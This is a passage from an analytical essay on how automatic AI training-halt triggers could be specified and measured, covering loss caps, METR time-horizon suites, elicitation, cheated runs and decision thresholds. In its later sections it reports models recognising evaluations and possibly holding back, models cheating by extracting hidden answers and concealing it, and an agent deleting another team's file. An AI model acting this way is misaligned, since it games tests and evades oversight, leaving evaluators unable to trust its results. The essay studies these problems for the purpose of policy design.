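| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Ivanov cites a trend of 16.6 points a year for the most capable models on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic's version of the index has a similar scale, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of progress, with almost no change in loss.

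These examples probably exaggerate the problem, because they come from a period when pretraining at OpenAI had mostly stalled. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A limit on loss would have had little effect during the stall but could have much more now.

Ivanov's estimate covers more recent models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line predicting a model's score on the index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%, so a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies'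 closed models, particularly if a cap left later training as one of the few ways to improve.

Kaplan expected companies to respond that way, and The Rupture Brief quotes his warning that it "may be a more dangerous path". Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a company could obey the limit and still build the system it was meant to delay.

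According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single cap with a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are much closer to what people are worried about, but they require most of the judgment that a loss limit was meant to avoid, because testers would have to elicit the model's full ability and decide how much of a company's progress to credit to its AI. Loss is easy to measure partly because it doesn't reflect what a model can do once its developer has finished training it.

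### Nobody to check the number

Larsen and colleagues still favoured the proposal as it stood. They thought a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the leading companies, and that an incomplete limit could become the basis for a better one. But they supported it only if a reasonable third party adjudicated, and they noted that Pachocki's post names no adjudicator. The Rupture Brief likewise found no outside verifier in a later essay by OpenAI's leaders. Kaplan, by contrast, suggested placing evaluators inside the companies.

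The formula requires the probability of every token in the text, so whoever takes the role will need access to the base model, which companies rarely release for their best products. Until someone has that access, a company whose base model measures 0.69 can decide for itself that its new tokenizer explains the figure and continue training.

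## Choosing the test version: frozen or revisable suites

The 40-hour clause specifies Suite version 1. Suppose version 2 has since come out, and testers run one model on both. It scores 34 hours on version 1 and 45 on version 2. The model exceeds the limit only on version 2, so whoever chooses the version decides whether training stops.

Something close to this happened in January 2026, when METR replaced version 1.0 of its suite with version 1.1. Its announcement lists these time horizons, in minutes, for models that it measured on both:

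| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

A three-hour limit would have let GPT-5's developer continue in December but stopped it in February. METR pointed out that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring about the method but doesn't help much when a clause compares a single number with a limit.

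### The case for freezing

If the suite stays the same while the rule is in force, the parties know what they agreed to, and nobody can move the threshold by changing the tasks. A developer can also estimate when it will reach the limit. On version 1.0, horizons had doubled about every 165 days since 2023, so a developer starting from Claude Opus 4.5 would have expected to reach 40 hours after about 17 months. On version 1.1, the doubling time was 131 days and the expected wait was about 12 and a half months, so the revision would have brought the date forward by about four months.

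### How a frozen suite wears out

Models outgrow the tasks in a test suite. METR (2026) reported that most tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 of the suite raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. About three weeks later, on 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and the top of that model's interval was more than five times its central estimate. In May, METR posted a notice that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

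A suite is saturated when a model solves nearly every task in it. The model's estimated horizon then depends on the few long tasks it still fails. If it failed none, the fitted curve would never fall to one half, and the formula would give no finite answer. To apply a 40-hour limit using a saturated suite, the certifier would have to extrapolate, so freezing the suite to remove discretion can increase it instead.

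Freezing a suite also preserves its mistakes. For version 1.1, METR changed 40% of its 170 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work.

Tasks can also leak into training data, and the risk grows each time someone uses them. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, when it tests open models, looks for a hosting company that will not retain the data. As with a limit on loss, a leak would bring the halt forward, in this case by raising scores. Developers would therefore want to avoid leaks, but a rival that wanted everyone to stop could publish the tasks. Developers could also blame a leak for a high score. A company whose model scored 45 hours could say that the model had memorised some of the answers and that its true score was 34, and somebody would have to decide whether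 to accept that claim.

The failure that is hardest to notice is when the tasks stop representing the danger. If drafters are worried about AI that can run AI research by itself, automatically scored coding tasks were a reasonable proxy while models were bad at coding, but they are a worse one now. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, but METR also added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

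Models may be closing the gap on evaluation design. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR placed every model "clearly below the bar" in this area a year earlier, and now places Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on real tasks from its own work, including the two at the top of its capability index. A suite frozen in 2025 would probably halt training over skills that turned out easier to automate than the ones its drafters feared.

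### What the reviser controls

Revision can fix all of this, but whoever revises the suite can also move the threshold.

The most obvious way for a reviser to influence a halt is to choose different tasks. METR thought its new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and called this a natural consequence of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". Nothing suggests that METR acted in bad faith, and it had no halt to influence. A reviser with a halt at stake could make the same kind of change and give the same explanation.

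The estimates of how long people take on the tasks are less visible and affect the measured horizon at least as much. In METR's formula, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of the human time to the horizon, so raising every human time by 30% raises every horizon by 30%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates.

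*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the 34-hour model anywhere from 15 to 78 hours. METR's method averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A reviser who made that defensible change would move the model from 34 hours to between 44 and 50 without changing any tasks.

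Then there is the calculation. In March, METR described correcting a mistake in its regularization, the part of curve fitting that discourages extreme curves. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would be enough to take a 45-hour result down to 36. METR was right to fix the mistake. But if the parties had chosen 40 hours by looking at the uncorrected figures, the fix would have given developers more room than anyone had negotiated. A version is therefore frozen only if it includes the human times, the scoring code and the curve-fitting code as well as the tasks. (Drafters would also have to say something about elicitation.)

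### "As amended from time to time"

Legislatures often face this choice when a statute adopts a document that somebody else maintains, such as an electrical code. A static adoption uses the document as it stood on a particular date, while a dynamic adoption uses it "as amended from time to time", so the law changes whenever the document does.

The objection to dynamic adoption is that it delegates lawmaking. If Congress banned training models that score above 40 hours on whichever version of METR's suite is current, a nonprofit could change what is illegal by adding tasks, without any legislator voting on the change. US federal agencies cannot adopt outside publications this way. A regulation incorporates only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved, and a new edition needs a new approval.

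The objection doesn't always succeed. Under the Assimilative Crimes Act, people on federal land such as military bases can face federal prosecution for breaking the surrounding state's criminal law, including laws the state passes later. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld this as a continuing adoption by Congress rather than a delegation to the states. Justice Douglas dissented because he thought Congress had to make such laws itself. The majority's reasoning would be harder to apply to an AI test. A state legislature answers to voters and writes its criminal law mainly for its own residents, so it has little reason to use that law to manipulate what happens on an air force base. The people who write a test suite don't answer to voters, and their work might be used mainly to decide when to halt AI. American state courts have often been stricter about laws that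 adopt a private body's future standards.

Companies can agree to a changing standard by contract without raising this constitutional problem, but they would be accepting a limit they do not yet know.

If drafters don't say whether a test suite is frozen or revisable, a court may have to decide. *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) concerned a 1945 statute that gives international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. That immunity was almost absolute in 1945 but had become much narrower by the time of the case. The Supreme Court applied the narrower version, relying on an old canon that a reference to a general body of law follows that law as it changes, while a reference to a specific statute adopts it as it stood at the time. On that approach, a law that says "40 hours on Suite version 1" would stay tied to version 1. A law that says "a time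 horizon of 40 hours", with no suite named, might well follow the current suite, so whoever updated the suite would also change the law.

### Linking one version to another

Exam boards have a similar problem whenever they write a new exam, because candidates who take a harder version should not need the same raw mark to pass. They solve it with test linking, which converts scores on one version into scores on another.

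The new version repeats some of the old tasks, which serve as anchors. METR's revision left 102 of its original 170 tasks unchanged, so it had plenty to choose from. Testers then run a range of models on both versions and fit a model from item response theory, the statistics of how test-takers of different ability do on questions of different difficulty. The basic formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

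where θ is the ability of the AI model, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half.

METR's time-horizon curve is a special case of the item response formula, with θ = ln h, b = ln t and a = β. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need, while item response theory estimates it from which models succeed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the second approach to check the first on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Estimated difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily with task length elsewhere. Getting from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than getting from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

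Ability and difficulty have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every θ and every b changes no prediction, so fitting the two versions separately produces two scales that can't be compared directly. The anchors link the scales because they are the same tasks in both versions and should be equally difficult. If their average difficulty is 2.0 on the first scale and 1.7 on the second, testers add 0.3 to everything on the second. They may also have to stretch one scale, since the units are arbitrary too. If one anchor has become much easier relative to the others, it may have leaked, and testers can drop it.

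A cruder method ignores the anchors and converts the limit by how much models' horizons changed between versions. METR's figures show that this takes considerable judgment, because the result depends on which models are included. For the five models other than GPT-4, horizons rose by a geometric mean of 23%. If the suites in the clause differed in the same way, 40 hours on version 1 would correspond to 49 on version 2, and the model that scored 45 could continue. Including the two GPT-4 models turns the average into a fall of 4%, which gives a limit of 38.5 hours, and the model would have to stop. Using only Claude Opus 4.5, the model closest to the limit, gives 44.3 hours, which the model that scored 45 would narrowly exceed.

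Leaving out GPT-4 seems right, because results from a model that manages tasks of a few minutes can't show much about tasks of a week. Choosing between the five models and the single strongest is harder. Exam designers want a link to be the same whichever group of test-takers they use, which is called population invariance, and these figures clearly lack it. Drafters should at least leave the model under test out of the link, because its own ratio of 45 to 34 would convert the limit to 53 hours, which only repeats the version 1 result.

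The Epoch Capabilities Index extends the same idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, roughly as item response theory does for each task, and one ability score for each model. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, so old benchmarks that are too easy for today's models can still help compare them with models from 2022, through the models released in between. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Using the index, it found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Single benchmarks rarely stay useful long enough for such a comparison, and Epoch AI said the limiting factor in its analysis was the shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases.

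A trigger could avoid depending on any single suite by using an index like this. But adding a benchmark means refitting the whole index, which can change the scores of models already certified. Scores also differ between maintainers. Epoch AI's table gives o3 146.8, while Anthropic's internal version gives it 149, so a limit of 148 would have stopped o3 only on Anthropic's figures. At the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites, the 2.2-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress.

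Linking also assumes that both versions measure the same ability. If version 2 adds tasks like METR's evaluation design, a model can be far ahead on the coding anchors but behind on all the new tasks, and no single score conversion will be accurate for it. A change that large effectively sets a new threshold, and the parties should negotiate it as one.

### Rules for revising

In an overlap run, testers measure the same models on the old and new versions before switching. This is the cheapest safeguard, and the others depend on it. When METR changed the software it uses to run tests, it ran five models on the same old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result rose 34%, from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. The increase from 34 to 45 hours in the invented clause is 32%, so a difference of that size can appear without any change to the tasks. METR concluded that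 the software accounted for relatively little of the overall change in its estimates. An overlap requires several models, repeated runs, and access to the old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A halt agreement should probably oblige developers to keep a few old models running for this purpose.

Fixed revision dates stop a reviser from waiting to see who is close to the limit before changing the test. The World Anti-Doping Agency revises sport's list of banned substances every year, but a year is a long time between revisions of an AI test. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so a suite designed for models with 27-hour horizons would need tasks of around 270 hours to last until the next revision. Having two people attempt each of 50 such tasks would take 27,000 hours, or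 more than 13 years of full-time work. Quarterly revisions would allow much shorter tasks, since horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months, but they would also give the reviser four chances a year to move the threshold.

Requiring a supermajority to revise the suite makes it harder for one party to capture, but also lets a minority keep a bad suite in place. With five companies and a four-fifths rule, any two can block a revision. The companies nearest the limit may prefer to keep a saturated suite because it can't detect that they have reached the limit.

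An expiry date can change that incentive, depending on what happens when a version expires without a replacement. If the halt rule lapses too, companies that dislike it only have to wait. If training above some lower level has to stop until the parties approve a new version, those companies will want one approved quickly. The second default seems clearly better for a rule meant to be automatic, although it gives any party that wants a halt a reason to vote against new versions.

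Last, the version of the suite used for each model should be fixed on the day its testing starts, so that a revision can't affect a pending result. A flat ban on revising the suite while any result is pending would prevent revision altogether, because several companies release models every few weeks and some result will nearly always be pending. The link and the converted limit should be public before testing starts. If the parties had announced a limit of 49 hours on version 2 before anyone tested the model, its 34 hours on version 1 and its 45 on version 2 would both have fallen short, and the choice of version would not have mattered. A developer could still rush a model into testing the day before a stricter version took effect, so certificates issued under the old version should expire soon after the switch.

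## Running the test: choices that move the score

Even if the parties have agreed on Suite version 1, including its human times and its code, the 40-hour clause leaves open which copy of the model to test and how hard to try. Testers make at least seven choices to produce a score, and researchers have measured the effect of most of them.

### From checkpoint to grade

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. AISI, the UK institute, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. It had already reported on one checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when it received a newer one. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint was the first to solve a range called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Both checkpoints have the same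 name, so a certificate for "Claude Mythos Preview" would need to specify which one the tester used.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters. A model that refuses to write an attack program gets the same zero as a model that can't write one. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry account of testing practice, therefore advises testers to distinguish refusals from limits on capability. Testers usually do this by testing a version without the safeguards. AISI switched them off for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and has elsewhere described its disabling of providers' filters as common practice. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, but METR (2026) published no separate scores for the two, so the size of the safeguards' effect is unclear. For a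 halt, the version without safeguards seems the right one to test, since a developer can always remove its own safeguards.

To attempt long tasks, a model also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, lets it run commands and returns the results. In February, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and found no statistically significant difference between either product and its own scaffolds. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex in 14.5%. This is reassuring for testers who use generic scaffolds, though it covers only two models, and both products are mostly for people who check in on the work as it goes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) still warns that a custom scaffold can substantially change a model's score on the same benchmark.

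Computation per task can matter more. AISI found that about 8% of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite could be solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on a set of software tasks by about 25%. But when METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed. These results are compatible because extra tokens help only on tasks where the model was running out of them.

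A small budget can also hide a difference between models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with one-tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation when it runs to perform equally well.

The tester also has to choose how many attempts to allow and how to count them. METR typically gives a model eight attempts at each task and uses the share that succeed. A tester could instead pass the model if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 30% chance on each independent attempt would pass about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7^8). In the time-horizon formula, with β = 1, counting the best of eight independent attempts would multiply the horizon by 11. The real gain would be smaller, because models tend to fail some tasks every time. The choice isn't obvious. On "Cooling Tower", a success rate of 3 in 10 falls short of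 the one-half standard, but an attacker who can try ten times would probably get in.

The human baseline is the least certain input. In its March analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out, because some tasks rank among the longest partly because their times were overestimated, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. A rough correction reduced the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The same correction would lower the 34-hour model's horizon to 24 hours, with a range of 14 to 34.

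Finally, the score depends on who or what grades the work. In the scaffold comparison, METR's scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR re-scored those runs. Automatic graders can also be too generous. According to the title of a note linked in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), many of the changes that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, would not be merged into the project. Grading the code by whether a maintainer would accept it would presumably lower the scores.

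### When to stop trying

Suppose the tester gets 34 hours using a simple scaffold and a modest token budget. A second team spends three weeks improving the prompts and tools, allows more tokens, and gets 43. Both teams tested the same model on the same suite, and neither made a mistake, but going by the central estimates, training stops only if the second result counts.

The definition of a time horizon doesn't specify which result to use, because a model always completes tasks in some particular setup. The developer could attribute the extra nine hours to the second team's tools. A critic could reply that a fourth week of work might have produced 50 hours.

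A success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model reliably completes a task without cheating, it can do the task, whereas a failure shows only that it didn't do it for this tester. A certificate of "not reached" therefore depends partly on whether the tester tried hard enough. The developer's staff usually know best how to get the model to perform better, but they also have the most to lose if it reaches the threshold.

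Testers could keep adding effort until the score levels off. MIRI found some support for this rule, since performance reached a plateau past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined. But AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and thought more would probably still have improved their performance. A plateau may also depend on the setup. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses a single simple scaffold and treats its results as a conservative lower bound, because more elaborate search strategies might do better. A plateau is good evidence that a tester made an effort, but it doesn't show that nobody could get a higher score.

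Better elicitation can also lower a time horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. A tester who eliminated a model's careless mistakes could therefore move it further from the limit.

The clause could set the amount of effort in advance. AISI does this for its narrow cyber suite, allowing 2.5 million tokens per task with a simple scaffold, so that it can compare models over time. If the clause specified "40 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task" and named a scaffold, the second team's 43 hours would not count, and nobody would have to argue about whether the first team should have tried harder.

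A test with a fixed token budget does not measure a model's full ability, and AISI acknowledges that its cap understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks longer than eight hours with the cap, and on all six without it. Success rates without the cap are so high that AISI cannot calculate time horizons. Recent models also benefit most from extra tokens, so the same budget understates a new model's ability more than an old one's. The developer can use as many tokens as it likes once it has the certificate.

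A fixed budget is probably still the better choice for a trigger, as long as the drafters account for the budget when they set the limit. If they are worried about models that reach 40 hours when fully elicited, and extra effort usually raises horizons by the same proportion as from 34 to 43, the limit under the fixed budget should be about 32 hours. The 34-hour model would then trigger a halt. To learn that proportion, though, somebody has to do the open-ended elicitation on a few models and repeat it as models change.

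### Models that recognise the test

More effort by the tester may not help if the model is holding back. METR's 2026 progress report states that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them, can choose to behave better, and do so. METR was more cautious about whether models also hide what they are able to do, writing that capable models "may also moderate their performance". A model that did this would delay a halt, and its failures could look just like those of a weaker model.

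There is much less evidence that current models deliberately underperform on capability tests. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and this review helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also increased METR's confidence in the scores.

Neither check is conclusive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and a model could presumably underperform on purpose without mentioning it either. The checklist depends on the developer's honesty and on how well the developer knows its own model. By June, METR was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

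That model frequently broke the rules to get higher scores, which is some evidence that it wasn't deliberately underperforming.

### What to do with cheated runs

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows to improve its result. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

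| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Central figure above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. It normally counts cheated runs as failures, and on that basis Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* placed the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

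Each treatment has a drawback. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures assumes it couldn't have done the work honestly, when it may have found a quicker way. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but in this case it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Testers could also repeat the runs with stricter instructions, since METR believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. That would give whoever writes the instructions another way to influence the score.

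The standard rule also gives the lower time horizon to whichever of two equally capable models cheats more, so that model can continue training for longer. A developer close to the limit would have little reason to fix the cheating before the test, although its customers might want it fixed.

Cheating rates vary enough for this to matter. AISI found that every model it examined attempted to cheat on its cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Asking the models didn't solve this, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

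The differences on ordinary tasks are larger. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* found cheating in 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% by Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% by Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The benchmark covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

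The low rates for OpenAI's newest models suggest that the problem may be shrinking for some developers. But Gray Swan's scenarios differ too much from METR's tasks to show that those models would cheat less on METR's suite. METR also pointed out that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

Testers have to find the cheating before they can apply any of the three treatments. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, but AISI warned that pressure to work quickly could make this difficult.

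### Judging the test by its result

METR calculated three incompatible horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR therefore used what it already believed about the model's abilities to decide how seriously to take the measurements.

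The sociologist Harry Collins called this kind of circle the experimenter's regress. In *Changing Order* (1985), he studied a dispute among physicists over gravitational waves. Joseph Weber reported detecting them around 1970, but others who built detectors found nothing. The physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect before they could tell whether a detector worked, but they needed a working detector to find out. Collins contrasted this with building a laser, which the builder can test by checking whether the beam vaporises concrete.

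The philosopher Allan Franklin objected in 1994 that physicists had independent reasons to reject Weber's results. For example, a time-zone mistake had led Weber to report signals from two detectors as simultaneous when they were hours apart. Franklin seems right that people can often find such errors without first agreeing on the answer. A tester who sees a model copy a hidden solution can disqualify the run without knowing the model's true horizon.

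People look for errors mainly when a result surprises them. In its scaffold comparison, METR analyzed failures mainly on tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds. This was sensible and uncovered some broken software. But correcting only unexpected failures can only raise a score, and correcting only unexpected successes has the opposite effect.

Suppose a tester expects a score of about 34 hours and gets 43. She reads the transcripts, finds two long tasks on which the model cheated, and correctly marks them as failures, which lowers the score to 38. If the first result had been 34, she might never have read the transcripts or found any correct answers that the scoring code had rejected. This is a particular problem for automatic halts, because the sudden jumps in capability they are meant to catch are also the results most likely to look like mistakes.

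Testers can reduce the bias by reviewing the same number of transcripts whatever the score, ideally under a plan published beforehand. They can also check their setup on an older model whose horizon they already know. Collins doubted that calibration could fully remove the circularity, because it assumes that the known signal resembles the unknown one. His doubt applies here too, since no earlier public model had cheated as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's scaffold. A successful run with an older model would have given little warning of what went wrong.

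## Settling results that could be read either way

A careful tester can still get the invented result of 34 hours, with a 95% interval from 18 to 64, against a limit of 40. Training stops if the decision rule compares the upper end of the interval with the limit, and continues if the rule uses the central estimate or the lower end.

Two parties could agree on the suite, the limit and every figure in the test report, and still disagree by half a year about when to stop, because they use different rules for reading the interval. The interval extends by a factor of about 1.9 in each direction. If later results are equally uncertain, the upper-end rule stops training once the central estimate passes 21 hours, and the lower-end rule stops it only once the estimate passes 75. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, getting from 21 to 75 hours takes about six and a half months.

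### The chance that the model is over the limit

A more flexible rule would use the probability that the true horizon exceeds 40 hours. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (a lognormal distribution), its standard deviation on that scale is

σ = ln(64/18) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.324

The limit is then ln(40/34) / 0.324 ≈ 0.50 standard deviations above the estimate, and about 31% of a bell curve lies above that point.

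That 31% is the probability that the model is over the limit only if the tester had no useful information beforehand, which is rarely true. Suppose earlier models and the general trend suggested 25 hours, with the same relative uncertainty as the test. Combining this with the test result gives an estimate of about 29 hours and an 8% chance of exceeding the limit. If the trend had suggested 45 hours, the chance would be 46%. A certifier who can choose the prior information can therefore determine the result, so a rule based on probability should either specify the prior or exclude it.

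### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that the model is over the limit, F the cost of halting a model that is under it, and M the cost of letting one that is over it continue. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and continuing has an expected cost of p × M. Halting is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed halt and a false halt are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a missed halt is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10%. For the 34-hour model, halting is right if a missed halt is more than about 2.25 times as bad as a false one.

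The same formula gives the costs that the simpler rules take for granted.

| Training stops when | Probability required | Implied view of the costs | Central estimate that triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower end exceeds 40 | 97.5% | A false halt is 39 times as bad | 75 hours |
| The central estimate exceeds 40 | 50% | Both mistakes are equally bad | 40 hours |
| The upper end exceeds 40 | 2.5% | A missed halt is 39 times as bad | 21 hours |

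Drafters who use a 95% interval out of habit have therefore chosen a ratio of 39 to 1 in one direction or the other, probably without discussing it.

Measuring the model cannot determine F and M. A false halt deprives the developer of revenue and its customers of a better product, and it may delay useful research. A missed halt could harm people who have no connection with the company. Comparing those losses is a policy judgment, and testers have no special skill at it.

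Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because accepting a hypothesis means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would want more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

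Jeffrey's arrangement seems right for a halt, though it leaves the testers some discretion. They would report 31%, and the drafters would already have fixed the cutoff. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply and pointed out that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis. Testers run into this problem when they choose how to treat cheated runs. That choice moved GPT-5.6 Sol's central figure from 11 hours to more than 270.

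### Guard bands

Inspectors face the same problem whenever they check a product against a limit with an imperfect instrument. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, describes the usual solution, a guard band, which is a margin between the legal limit and the reading at which the inspector acts.

The margin can go on either side of the limit. A police officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit, using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%, should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. Anti-doping laboratories similarly allow for measurement error when they set decision limits for some substances. An inspector checking that a bridge cable is strong enough would put the margin on the other side and reject cables that measure slightly above the minimum.

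Suppose the drafters of the 40-hour clause decide that a missed halt is nine times as bad as a false one. With the uncertainty in the example, they should set the halt at a reading of about 26 hours, a guard band of almost 14 hours. They can publish that figure in advance, so the certifier only has to compare the reading with it.

A published band works only for the uncertainty its drafters assumed. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. The ends differ by a factor of about six and a half, or nearly ten months of progress at the recent pace. Because 16 hours is a minimum, a certifier can't tell whether a more capable test suite would have put the model above 26 hours, or above 40. A rule based on the upper end of the interval would stop training, while one based on the lower end would not. A rule based on the central estimate would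 lack a proper central estimate.

Drafters could instead recalculate the band for each result, which would change what developers want from the test. If uncertainty counts against the developer, a company whose model measures 34 hours has a reason to pay for more tasks, because narrowing the interval to between 30 and 39 hours would let it continue even under the upper-end rule. The company does better with a small, noisy suite if uncertainty counts in its favour.

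### Running the test again

People who get an unclear result naturally want to repeat the test. But suppose that a model safely under the limit still sets off a false alarm in 10% of runs. The chance of at least one alarm in five independent runs is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Anyone who could order reruns and stop at the first alarm could probably halt a rival's training eventually. A developer could also rerun a test until its own model passed. If the test catches an over-limit model 80% of the time, a developer allowed to run it up to five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean result.

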